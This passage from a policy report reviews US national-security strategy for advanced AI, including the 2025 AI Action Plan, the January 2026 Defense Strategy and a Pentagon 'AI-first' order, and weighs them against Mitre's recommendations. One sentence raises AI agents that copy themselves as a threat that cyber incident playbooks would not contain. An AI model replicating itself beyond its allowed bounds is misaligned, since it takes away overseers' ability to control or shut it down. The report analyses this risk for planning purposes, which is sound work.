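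This also gives Washington a reason to care about risks that the five problems leave out, since a permanent tyranny is irreversible wherever it arises. Deciding how much risk to accept is difficult. Every strategy in the table carries some chance of catastrophe, so forbidding any such chance would rule them all out. To apply a limit of 1 or 5 percent instead, planners would need the probabilities that Mitre and Predd chose not to give.

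A simpler fix is to also ask, for every strategy, who could use the AI against the public and who could stop them.

### What the US government has done

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, proposing more than 90 actions. The administration promised a vast expansion of AI infrastructure and energy under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" and wanted American AI to become the world's "gold standard" (text annotated in CNAS, 2025). CNAS noted that Biden had relied heavily on export controls, ending with a framework in January 2025 that caused a backlash among allies.

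The Action Plan is closest to Acceleration, but parts of it match Mitre's advice. The administration asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks, and proposed a virtual proving ground where the Pentagon could experiment with AI. It also wanted to update the government's cyber incident playbooks to cover failures of AI systems. Those updates would be a start on contingency planning, but procedures for handling a faulty chatbot won't help much against agents that copy themselves.

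The plan addresses some of the five problems better than others. To make it harder for nonexperts to build biological weapons, the administration proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But it also encouraged open-weight models, which could make the same problem worse. It supported research on how to understand and control AI. The plan offers little to reduce instability, since its diplomatic chapter is about exporting American AI and countering Chinese influence.

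The National Defense Strategy that Mitre had hoped to influence came out in January 2026 with four priorities: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to pay more, and rebuilding the defence industry. AGI was not among them. That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. His order is in the spirit of Mitre's second recommendation but demands much faster adoption, and 30 days is probably too short to learn when a model fails.

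Many of the later steps, including the order restricting Anthropic's newest models and the December warning about cryptography, were reactions to events. RAND's game designers had predicted this pattern of one response after another.

Even sympathetic observers wanted a more deliberate strategy. Mahmood (2026) wrote *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The paper described AI product releases as "national security events" and warned against thinking only about cyberattacks. Mazarr and Agachi had made a similar complaint six months earlier, crediting the Action Plan with useful short- and medium-term steps but finding that few people were working on a comprehensive national strategy. The two complaints came from institutions with quite different politics,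 so they are hard to attribute to partisanship.
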